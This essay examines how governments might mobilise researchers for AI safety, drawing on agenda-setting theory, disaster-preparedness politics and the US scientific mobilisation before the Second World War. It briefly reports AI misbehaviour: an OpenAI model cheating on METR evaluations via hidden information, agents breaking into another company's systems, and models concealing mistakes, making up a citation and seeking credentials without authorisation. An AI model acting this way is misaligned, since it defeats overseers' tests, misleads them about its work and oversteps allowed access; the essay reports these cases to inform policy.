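# How governments mobilise researchers for AI risk and transformative AI

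## What does it mean for a government to mobilise researchers, and why might AI risk call for it?

A government mobilises researchers when it deliberately draws many of them to a single problem by hiring them, contracting with their employers, offering grants or access to things they need, or appealing to their sense of duty. Governments do this occasionally, but much of the time they let the researchers they fund choose the questions. The best-known case of mobilisation is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In the 2020s some scientists and officials have asked whether artificial intelligence calls for something similar. They expect AI to become transformative, meaning that it would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and they doubt that anyone yet knows how to keep such systems under control.

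In ordinary science funding, researchers propose projects, other scientists review them, and an agency pays for the best, often many months later. In a mobilisation, the government chooses the goal first and then looks for people who can reach it. It also divides the work so that laboratories don't repeat what others have finished. This disrupts careers and other research, and it makes sense only if time is short.

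Mobilising researchers is different from regulation, which tells firms what they must or may not do. A regulator can manage without new research if safe practice is already known. For AI that knowledge is partly missing, so a government may need research before it can write good rules. In May 2024, 25 AI experts writing in the journal *Science* asked for both rules and research capacity. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, they wanted compulsory risk assessments with enforceable consequences, and fast-acting expert institutions with far more money than almost any government then planned to give them.

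A government that wants to move researchers can use several levers:

- Direct hiring: the state puts researchers on its own payroll.
- Contracts: it pays universities or firms to do specified work in their own laboratories.
- Grants: it pays for work that researchers propose within a field it has chosen.
- Secondment: it borrows people from their employers for a fixed period.
- Prizes: it pays whoever first reaches a stated result.
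- Access: it opens up computers, data or AI models that researchers couldn't otherwise use.
- Secrecy and compulsion: it classifies the work, drafts people or orders firms to cooperate.

Governments have already tried some of the milder measures on AI, including grants and voluntary arrangements. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a state body that tests AI models and studies how to make them safer, runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. With its first 60 awards, total support from the institute and its partners, including Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, came to £27 million. In mid-2026, US President Trump signed an order on evaluation of and early access to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The arrangement is voluntary, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* notes, so it lasts only as long as the companies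 agree to it.

### What the research is about

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its output scores well on the training tasks, but nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. UK AISI also includes in alignment the work of avoiding harmful side effects and keeping the system under human oversight. It warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on more capable ones.

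An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or is inclined to do. METR, an American non-profit, specialises in evaluations. It gives models long tasks in software, research and hacking, and looks for behaviour that could undermine the tests, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information that could help it finish them. When a model does this, a high score doesn't show that it can do the task, and a clean record on a safety test is doubtful too. Developers can penalise cheating during training, but only when they catch it, so they may end up with a model that cheats in ways they miss. Researchers still need to work out how to tell an honest model from one that has learned to avoid detection, and more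 diligent testing with existing methods won't necessarily be enough.

Research on AI risk is easy to confuse with work that makes AI more powerful or useful, because "investing in AI" can describe both. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* found that 28 US federal agencies had AI contracts in 2026, up from 17 in 2022, and that the new contracts in the two largest industry categories had a potential value of about $4.1 billion. An agency can buy a great deal of AI this way without anyone learning whether the models are trustworthy.

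Safety research and capability research overlap. A model that does what its user meant, for example, is both safer and easier to sell. When Anthropic, a leading AI company, published figures on its use of computing power in September 2026, it classed work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Some also argue that researchers have to build advanced AI to understand how to protect against it, an argument that Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* calls counterintuitive. If that's right, a safety effort without access to the strongest models will study the wrong thing. But a government could also use this argument to spend heavily on bigger models in the name of safety, and so bring the danger closer.

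### Would firms do it anyway?

Economists call something a public good when people can benefit from it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for others. Much safety research is a public good in this sense. Suppose a company spends $100 million and finds a reliable way to detect when a model is hiding something. If it publishes the method, every rival can use it, so the company bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. If it keeps the method secret, its rivals' models stay as dangerous as before. Either way, the research takes staff and computers away from the company's next product. Much of the damage from an accident might also fall on people who aren't its customers. A company that weighs only its own costs and gains will therefore do less safety research than the public would want.

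Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, one of the 25 experts, said companies and public funders should give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. That fraction is a judgement, since the public-good argument implies that firms will spend too little but doesn't establish how much would be enough. The argument is also weaker for some kinds of work than for others. Firms pay to stop chatbots from leaking customers' data because they have their own reasons to prevent it, but they have much less reason to pay for methods that any competitor could copy, or for independent tests of other firms' models.

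Even where the argument holds, it supports only public funding, and a patient programme of grants might be enough. The case for mobilisation also depends on the research being urgent. The *Science* paper asked governments to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, says that using AI to do AI research could speed up progress with little warning. They are unsure how large that effect would be, and look for measures that would be worthwhile even if it never happened. But if progress does speed up, research on the usual schedule will come too late to be of much use.

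The companies say they already do this work. Anthropic told a Mint columnist, for *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, that safety runs through all its key teams and is "not siloed into one function". The companies also have the models. Fist and colleagues, who want a more capable government, accept that much of the best information stays inside companies. A specialist who leaves a leading lab for a ministry may lose access to the systems that made the move seem urgent.

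Researchers are in short supply, as well as money. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggled to hire enough researchers despite the funds it had raised. MATS Research, which helps people enter the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations were hiring so selectively that promising candidates couldn't get in. A government that started hiring with a large budget might mostly take experts from other organisations in the field.

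That is a serious objection to hiring specialists away from the labs, but a weaker one to training new specialists or giving outsiders better access. A firm can share access when it wants to. Anthropic, for example, says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

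The companies' answer also assumes that they will keep the work going. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment team" and promised 20% of its computing power to safety research, but it dissolved the team within a year, according to Mint. Other developers have hardly started. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek "basically don't have safety teams", according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), written by a contractor who tried to map the whole field that spring.

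Charity covers part of the gap. A $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into another company's systems in 2026. But the next surge in such funding depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock-market listings. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of these firms is coming to depend on how highly investors value them. China has no comparable foundation. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* explains that the initiative there falls to the state, because the law places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party and independent safety work has almost no money.

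### How many people work on it

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is the fullest public headcount of the field. It estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same writer had estimated 400 in 2022. For the 2025 figure, the writer listed the organisations known to work on AI safety, 70 technical and 49 non-technical, and made an intuitive guess at each one's staff size from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

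The guess is probably low because it leaves out people at AI companies who spend only part of their time on safety. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true number of technical researchers might be 50 to 100% higher than the count, or 900 to 1,200. The writer attributed some of those increases to a change in method. The spring 2026 mapping project funded by MATS Research should give better figures for staff and spending, and its contractor expected MATS to publish later in the year. Counting was difficult for that project too, because some people hold posts at several organisations and some charities devote only part of their effort to AI.

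At the request of the columnist in Mint, the London firm Glass.ai separately estimated the number of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI by searching LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%, even though it included fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figure was too low but didn't offer another, and xAI didn't respond.

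Total spending is harder to estimate. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that this one funder committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and substantially more since then. A rough estimate for the whole field is $550 million a year, assuming 1,100 people at half a million dollars each in pay and overheads. Best Practice AI's *How much is being invested globally in AI* gives an estimate of $660 billion for the big technology companies' AI infrastructure in 2026, over a thousand times that sum. The comparison is loose because the smaller figure leaves out computing, while the larger is a second-hand figure for infrastructure that serves customers as well as research.

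The gap is narrower when measured by computing power within a single company, which is a fairer comparison. Soni reports that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the part used by AI systems doing research themselves. Anthropic has presented itself since its founding as the more safety-focused lab, so its rivals may well devote a smaller share to safety.

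Whether safety is catching up depends on whether one counts papers or staff. A Georgetown University study that Semafor covered in 2024 found that safety made up 2% of AI research, and the *Science* paper estimated 1 to 3% of publications. By 2026 safety accounted for about 8% of the papers accepted at two of the main machine-learning conferences, though these counts use different definitions. Headcounts look less encouraging. The LessWrong analysis puts growth in technical safety staff at 21% a year, while a reader reckoned that capabilities staff were growing by 30 to 40%.

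None of this shows how many people the problem needs. The Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon, took about 400,000. According to the LessWrong post that gives the count, a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. If so, a mobilisation for AI safety could be small by historical standards and still make the field several times larger.

Much of the feared harm would come from systems that nobody has built yet, so the danger can grow for years without a clear starting point. Today's failures are mostly visible to specialists. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, models concealed mistakes, made up a citation and sought credentials without authorisation. Few of today's failures are focusing events, the sudden and visible harms that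 push a problem onto the political agenda.

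## Why do governments usually wait for a visible disaster?

Governments usually pay less attention to a risk that builds slowly, without a clear starting point or a decisive event, than to budgets, wars and hospital queues. Political scientists have tried to explain this since at least the 1970s. Most of their explanations concern what attracts a government's attention, how long that attention lasts, and what the government can get done before it moves on.

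In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that American public interest in most domestic problems follows a five-stage cycle. At first only experts and interest groups worry, though conditions may already be bad. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel sure that the country can solve the problem quickly if it tries. In the third stage, they find out what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Interest then declines as people get discouraged or bored and another issue takes over. In the last stage, the problem remains largely unsolved and gets only occasional bursts of attention.

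Downs thought the excitement was useful because the agencies and programmes that a government creates in the second stage usually outlast that stage. Peters and Hogwood (1985) compared the creation and reorganisation of US government bodies with public opinion, and found that this activity normally peaked in a policy area when public concern was highest or just afterwards. A new AI research institute would therefore have the best chance of being created during an alarm, when officials have the least time to design it well.

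John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* helps explain why governments often do little even about problems that get wide attention. Kingdon described three mostly independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, many issues compete for the attention of officials, who learn of them through statistics, reports on existing programmes or sudden crises. In the policy stream, specialists develop and debate solutions. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and what politicians take the national mood to be. A major change becomes possible when the three streams come together in a "policy window", which may be open only briefly. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say the framework is for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way, as they certainly can with AI.

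According to the theory, a solution has to exist before officials turn to the problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to something else before anyone can work through the options from scratch, and that most policy windows close unused. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon as saying that successful "policy entrepreneurs" wait in and around government "with their solutions at hand".

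Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital network and legislators are willing, for about a month, to spend a billion dollars on research. If someone has already drafted a programme, with a list of research problems, laboratories that could work on them and an agreement on access to models, the legislators can fund it. Otherwise the money will probably go to whichever agency has a proposal ready, even if the proposal has little to do with what went wrong.

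Kingdon's account is hard to test, because after any reform one can say that the streams must have joined. Thomas Birkland made one part of it more precise by defining a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals possible future harm, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" focusing events, since nobody can tell in advance which will have much effect. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and that organised groups then often tried either to widen the issue or to contain it.

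That struggle can decide whether a disaster changes policy. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act. School shootings also attract enormous attention but often change little, because rival groups promote competing accounts of the cause. An AI disaster could go the same way, with the developer blaming the user, the user blaming the model and others blaming the lack of regulation.

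### Dangers without a single event

These theories suit oil spills better than threats that build over years. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) call such a slow-building threat a creeping crisis. They define it as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, is foreshadowed by smaller events, receives varying degrees of attention and is inadequately addressed by the authorities. Danger and attention can grow at different speeds. American politicians hardly spoke of AIDS for years while many people were dying of it, and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died in 1985.

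Politicians have several reasons to delay acting on a threat. If they acknowledge it, people will ask why they neglected it before. They may have no remedy, or may be blamed if the one they try fails. Society may also depend on the source of the danger, as it does on the cheap antibiotics whose overuse breeds resistant bacteria. Treating a symptom can also make matters worse by reducing concern. If a developer fixes the particular flaw behind an AI incident, people stop worrying, although the training method that produced the flaw may go on producing others.

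Boin and colleagues offer a definition and a set of research questions rather than a test. A creeping crisis is also much easier to recognise after it has erupted. Experts warn of many threats that fade away, and a list of creeping crises leaves those out, so a government can't use the concept to decide which of today's warnings to believe.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers compare a slow crisis with Birkland's sudden ones. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) counted mentions of COVID-19 and several earlier diseases in the *New York Times* and in the record of US congressional debates since 1995. They found that the pandemic had a profound effect on both, but that it didn't fit the definition of a focusing event because experts had expected a pandemic, it arrived gradually, and it wasn't confined to one place. It also hadn't yet led to much learning about how to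 handle similar hazards, though they were writing only about a year into it.

Two of their observations are more hopeful for people worried about AI. When bad figures accumulate fast enough, as they did in the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, politicians can react much as they would to a sudden shock. Research on earlier disasters also suggests that opportunities for policy change arise more from repeated experience of a problem than from a single event. People who work on AI risk often talk of a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to reveal a danger but short of a catastrophe. Perhaps a series of lesser incidents, like the one in 2026, can do more to make governments act than one dramatic accident.

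### What voters reward

Politicians might still prepare for disasters if voters rewarded them for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters do, using county data from every state except Alaska for the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then compared federal spending in each county over the three years before an election with the county's damage from natural disasters and its vote for the president's party.

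Their main equation was roughly:

vote share = *a* × damage + *b* × relief + *c* × preparedness + *d* × previous vote share + county effect + year effect + error

They measured damage and spending as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person, so that a few counties with huge payments don't dominate the result. The county effect removes permanent differences between counties, and the year effect removes national swings, such as those caused by a recession. *b* and *c* then show whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when spending there was higher than usual.

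Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Grants to local governments for clearing debris, for example, had no detectable effect. Healy and Malhotra found no reward for preparedness spending, for which the estimate was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

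Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles reduced damage in the current one by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million in spending prevented roughly $49.4 million in damage, or about $7.37 per dollar. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, but they wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money now. Assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, they put the total value of each dollar spent at about $15. Relief spending had no significant effect on future damage.

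Federal spending followed the same pattern as the votes. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. In the three years before the 1988 election it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief, but this fell to 5 cents before the 2004 election. Most of that later preparedness money went on grants to fire services that had more to do with terrorism.

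Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief spread over three years, so the data don't support the idea that voters have short memories. Voters also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term, so confusion over who deserved the credit probably isn't the explanation either. Bigger projects did no better. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage, and they couldn't directly test another plausible explanation, that people can't see the damage a flood would have done without the levee.

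The $15 figure is an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project may be less valuable. Floods and storms also happen often enough for researchers to compare thousands of places with and without protection. Nobody can do this for a new kind of AI accident, so the study is much better evidence about political incentives than about the size of the return on AI safety research.

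Later research suggests that voters are somewhat more discerning. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but responded far more strongly to what those officials did afterwards. When a president refused a governor's request for disaster aid, for instance, the president lost votes and the governor gained them.

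Some evidence also suggests that a government can make preparedness visible. Through Project Impact, the US disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million in the late 1990s and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those places than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the scheme in 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people credited the scheme with limiting the damage.

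A large disaster changes minds for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, though experts had warned about the state's levees well before the storm. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named the levees and pumps among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, but that can hardly explain the whole drop.

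### When prevention works, nothing happens

If a government prevents a disaster, the public sees the expense and no disaster, just as it would if the danger had never been real. This problem, known as the preparedness paradox, makes it hard for honest officials to show that their precautions were needed. It also means that those who exaggerate a danger can always say their precautions worked.

The year-2000 computer bug is the usual example. Many programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and get ages, interest payments or expiry dates wrong. Governments and companies spent years and an estimated $300 billion or more worldwide checking and repairing their systems, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

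Those who think the money was well spent point out that engineers found real faults in testing and missed a few others. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. If that could happen after years of repairs, similar errors in banks and power networks might have done serious harm had the repairs not been made.

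Sceptics of the Y2K effort point out that Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet fared about as well, as did many small businesses and schools that hadn't prepared. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded that most organisations could have waited and fixed their less important systems as they failed. But the comparison is imperfect, because countries that spent little often relied less on old, interconnected computers and could install software that suppliers had already corrected at other people's expense.

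The Y2K repairs to critical systems were probably worth making, and a good deal of the other work probably was not. People still argue about this more than 25 years later, even though Y2K was an easy case in which everyone knew the fault, the remedy and the exact date of the danger. Researchers are unsure about all three for AI, so a successful safety programme might never be able to prove that it had prevented anything.

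### The opposite mistake

Acting before a disaster can also go wrong. In early 1976 a form of swine flu spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. The virus resembled the one scientists believed had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. Health officials told President Ford that a new pandemic was possible and that there was just enough time to prepare. In March he announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress quickly provided $135 million.

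Vaccinations began in October. By mid-December more than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix, and doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Officials halted the campaign. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. Even that small risk was hard to defend without a pandemic. The head of the Centers for Disease Control, who had pressed for the programme, lost his job.

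The officials may still have made a reasonable bet that turned out badly, since they faced a small chance of an enormous loss. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, made a more useful criticism. They argued that officials had treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as one decision, and hadn't settled what evidence would make them reconsider. Officials could have made and stored the vaccine, then waited for a second outbreak before using it. Defenders of the campaign replied that flu can cross a country faster than health services can vaccinate the population. That is a fair point, but it was weaker by December, when the virus still hadn't turned up anywhere else.

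### Acting on AI while experts disagree

In 1976 most of the government's advisers at least agreed on what to do, but AI experts disagree about how large the danger is, when it might arrive and what research would reduce it.

Some experts expect severe risks soon. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A year later, 25 experts wrote in *Science* that there might be little time to prepare. Researchers in the wider field disagree about the risk. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question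 was worded.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), agree with more alarmed experts that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. Unlike those experts, they think the pace at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic model, for example, still has to reorganise its records, its staff and its rules on who is liable for mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They consider resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence.

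Slow adoption offers more protection against harms that have to pass through slow institutions. Job losses mostly do, because an employer has to reorganise the work first. An AI agent can break into a computer network without any such reorganisation, so slow adoption offers much less protection there. How soon severe risk could arrive affects where a government should send its researchers. If it is close, the government most needs specialists in alignment and evaluation, who are few, and it needs more of them quickly. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a crash programme aimed at superintelligence could draw talent away from securing ordinary software or strengthening public health. Some work would be useful in both cases, such as investigating AI incidents and defending networks against automated attacks.

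Forecasts don't settle the matter. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, in April and May 2026. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Governments may have less time than these dates suggest, because the milestone is very demanding and a much weaker system could still do great damage. If the dates are the forecasters' midpoints, they also leave an even chance that it happens sooner. Forecasts about AI also go out of date fast.

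A government that waits for these groups to agree may wait until the harm has happened, because a catastrophe is the evidence most likely to convince everybody. Milder evidence is open to dispute because models sometimes cheat on tests, as METR found, and AI companies hold much of the relevant information. Training a specialist also takes years, while the opportunity to change policy may last only months. People can agree that a danger exists without agreeing on its size. Scientists got governments to fund work on ozone, acid rain and asteroids while much about those hazards was still uncertain.

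Yet acting before experts agree carries risks besides the money spent. A government has to decide which experts to believe, and those who lose the argument can tell the next government that the programme was a mistake. It may recruit scarce researchers to study the wrong danger, or fund the development of more powerful models on the grounds that it is studying them. If the threat does not appear, the public may be slower to believe the next warning, even if it is correct.

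The swine flu review suggests that governments could reduce these costs by building the capacity to respond before deciding whether to use it. A government could train researchers, pay for tests and secure access to models now, and decide in advance what findings would justify a much larger effort. Fist and colleagues look for low-regret measures of this kind. But the agreed warning signs are useful only if tests can detect them, and a modest programme might let politicians feel that they have dealt with the problem. Research capacity is also harder to maintain than a vaccine stockpile, because AI researchers need current models to study and a reason not to leave for better-paid jobs. The government would have to fund this every year, even when nothing happens, and Healy and Malhotra found that voters don't reward that kind of spending.

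## How did the United States mobilise its scientists before it entered the Second World War?

The United States began drawing civilian scientists into military research in June 1940, eighteen months before the attack on Pearl Harbor brought it into the war. Few governments have organised researchers on that scale before suffering a disaster themselves. But the danger was easy to see, since Germany had invaded Poland in September 1939 and was defeating France as the effort began. The government was much slower to act on the atomic bomb, which then existed only in physicists' calculations.

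### Two years from warning to decision

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, which releases energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany after Hitler took power, saw that a splitting nucleus might also release neutrons, which would split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. He feared that Germany would use such a reaction to build a bomb. Szilard had little influence in Washington, so in the summer of 1939 he enlisted Albert Einstein and Alexander Sachs, an economist who had advised President Franklin Roosevelt.

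In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, dated 2 August, Einstein (1939) told the president that uranium might soon become an important source of energy and urged quick action. Sachs feared that Roosevelt would overlook or misunderstand the letter, according to the Library of Congress (2020), so he waited for a meeting and read it to him on 11 October. Events in Europe had kept the president busy. OSTI's *einstein letter*, a US Energy Department history, recounts that Szilard and his colleagues took the delay to mean that he didn't consider the threat serious.

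Roosevelt acted within days of meeting Sachs. He appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium made up of three officials who had other duties: Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the Army and Navy. They met Szilard and other physicists on 21 October and reported on 1 November, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb's development. They recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments, but the first money they obtained came to only $6,000.

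In June 1940 Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) to organise civilian research on weapons, and it took over Briggs's committee. Fission research now had regular funding, and several universities received contracts that autumn. But the NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military value. In April 1941 their chairman, Vannevar Bush, asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The reviewers recommended a much stronger effort but expected it to take years to produce anything useful. Briggs then asked for three times as much money, which still brought the programme's budget to only a few hundred thousand dollars.

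The doubters had a reasonable case, because good physicists were scarce and radar could help in the war already under way. To change their minds, someone had to show that a bomb might be ready in time. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, had worked out that a bomb made from uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would need far less material than physicists had assumed. A British committee code-named MAUD took up their work. It estimated that ten kilograms would produce an enormous explosion, and that a bomb could fit into existing aircraft and be ready in about two years, as OSTI describes.

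The British sent their findings to Briggs and heard almost nothing back. In late August 1941 Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who worked in Britain, flew to the United States, officially to discuss radar but also to find out why. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* quotes his description of Briggs as an "inarticulate and unimpressive man" who had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant met the committee, then Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, and others, according to the foundation.

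Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that Bush and his colleague James Conant had received a draft of the MAUD report in July through the NDRC's London office. The story of the safe therefore exaggerates how much one official delayed the American bomb. Briggs kept the estimate from the scientists on his own committee, but Bush and Conant could still take it to the president. Oliphant probably helped most by winning over American physicists whose opinions Bush valued.

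In October 1941 Bush took the question of an atomic bomb to Roosevelt. He cautioned that the evidence came only from laboratory experiments and that nobody knew whether anyone could separate enough uranium for a weapon. Roosevelt told him to go ahead. The president made this decision before Pearl Harbor, but he pressed Bush to move as fast as possible only after the attack.

### Vannevar Bush's agency

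Bush got a much quicker answer when he asked for an organisation to work on weapons in general. He was an engineer who had helped run the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and now headed the Carnegie Institution, a private research body. On 12 June 1940, after German forces had broken the French defences, he brought Roosevelt a one-page proposal for what became the NDRC. Roosevelt approved it and formally created the committee on 27 June.

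*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) explains why this went so smoothly. Bush knew Washington from chairing the government's aeronautics committee, and he had respected colleagues who were ready to serve. Roosevelt could pay for the work from his discretionary budget without waiting for Congress. Bush also promised to add to the Army's and Navy's research rather than replace it, although the Naval Research Laboratory still treated his new organisation as a rival. Bush had a solution ready when what Kingdon calls a policy window opened, whereas Szilard had brought a warning and left others to work out the response.

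The National Defense Research Committee began with eight members and no other staff. The members included the presidents of Harvard and MIT, and Frank Jewett, who led both the National Academy of Sciences and Bell Labs. They recruited mainly people they already knew, which was quick because the American scientific community was still small. They also surveyed universities and compiled a list of their staff, equipment and current research.

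By October 1941, while the country was still at peace, their projects involved 78% of its top physicists and 52% of its top chemists, as ranked in a standard directory of scientists. The large sums had not yet arrived. The agency's first-year budget had been $6.2 million, about 1% of the $536 million it eventually spent on research.

In June 1941 Roosevelt enlarged the organisation into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush in charge and regular funding from Congress. OSRD could develop and test devices as well as pay for research. The NDRC became its weapons branch, and a new Committee on Medical Research dealt with disease and injury, which had usually killed more American servicemen than battle had.

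Scientists and military officers chose the problems together. An idea for a weapon could come from an NDRC section, the armed forces or an allied government. Specialists turned it into a proposal that covered the plan, possible contractors, cost and duration. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision, immediately if the matter was urgent. In medicine, laboratories proposed the projects and more than thirty expert committees graded them. Bush mainly considered whether a project would help win this war. He ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets because he thought the rockets would come too late.

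OSRD mostly paid universities and firms to do government research in their own laboratories instead of hiring their staff, an approach now called the contract model. During the First World War, scientists had left their laboratories for war work, which disrupted universities and firms. Under a contract, a chemist could start almost at once with familiar equipment and assistants. The arrangement also reassured academics who feared government control. When the parts of a system had to work together, OSRD instead gathered researchers in one place. Radar researchers from across the country moved to a new Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people.

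*Industrializing a small field* (2026), a post on LessWrong, recommends that AI safety funders recruit as Bush did, by approaching established research groups in related fields and asking what they need to change direction, instead of waiting for applications. That makes sense when funders know which skills they lack. But Bush could appeal to patriotism, and his colleagues already knew most of the leading people. Relying on such networks also concentrated the money. MIT received 23% of OSRD's research spending, and ten universities together received more than 60%. Senator Harley Kilgore, a leading critic, complained that small firms, independent inventors and less famous universities were largely left out.

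### What the contracts offered

Before the war, the US government had paid for very little outside research except in agriculture. It had no settled way to give scientists the autonomy they wanted while staying accountable to taxpayers. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) addressed this with contracts that stated a problem in general terms and set a date for the final report, but left the method to the researchers. The government was paying for research effort rather than a promised device, which suited problems that might have no solution.

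Contracts were short, often about six months, and both sides understood that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. The NDRC could review a project within a week and send a letter of intent, so researchers usually started weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

OSRD wanted its contractors to break even, so it had to cover overheads such as buildings, heating and administration as well as wages and materials. The NDRC at first covered overheads by paying universities an extra 50% of their labour costs and firms an extra 100% (Gross and Sampat 2020, *Organizing Crisis Innovation*). According to *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat 2021), these generous rates were meant to make it worthwhile for institutions to lend their best people.

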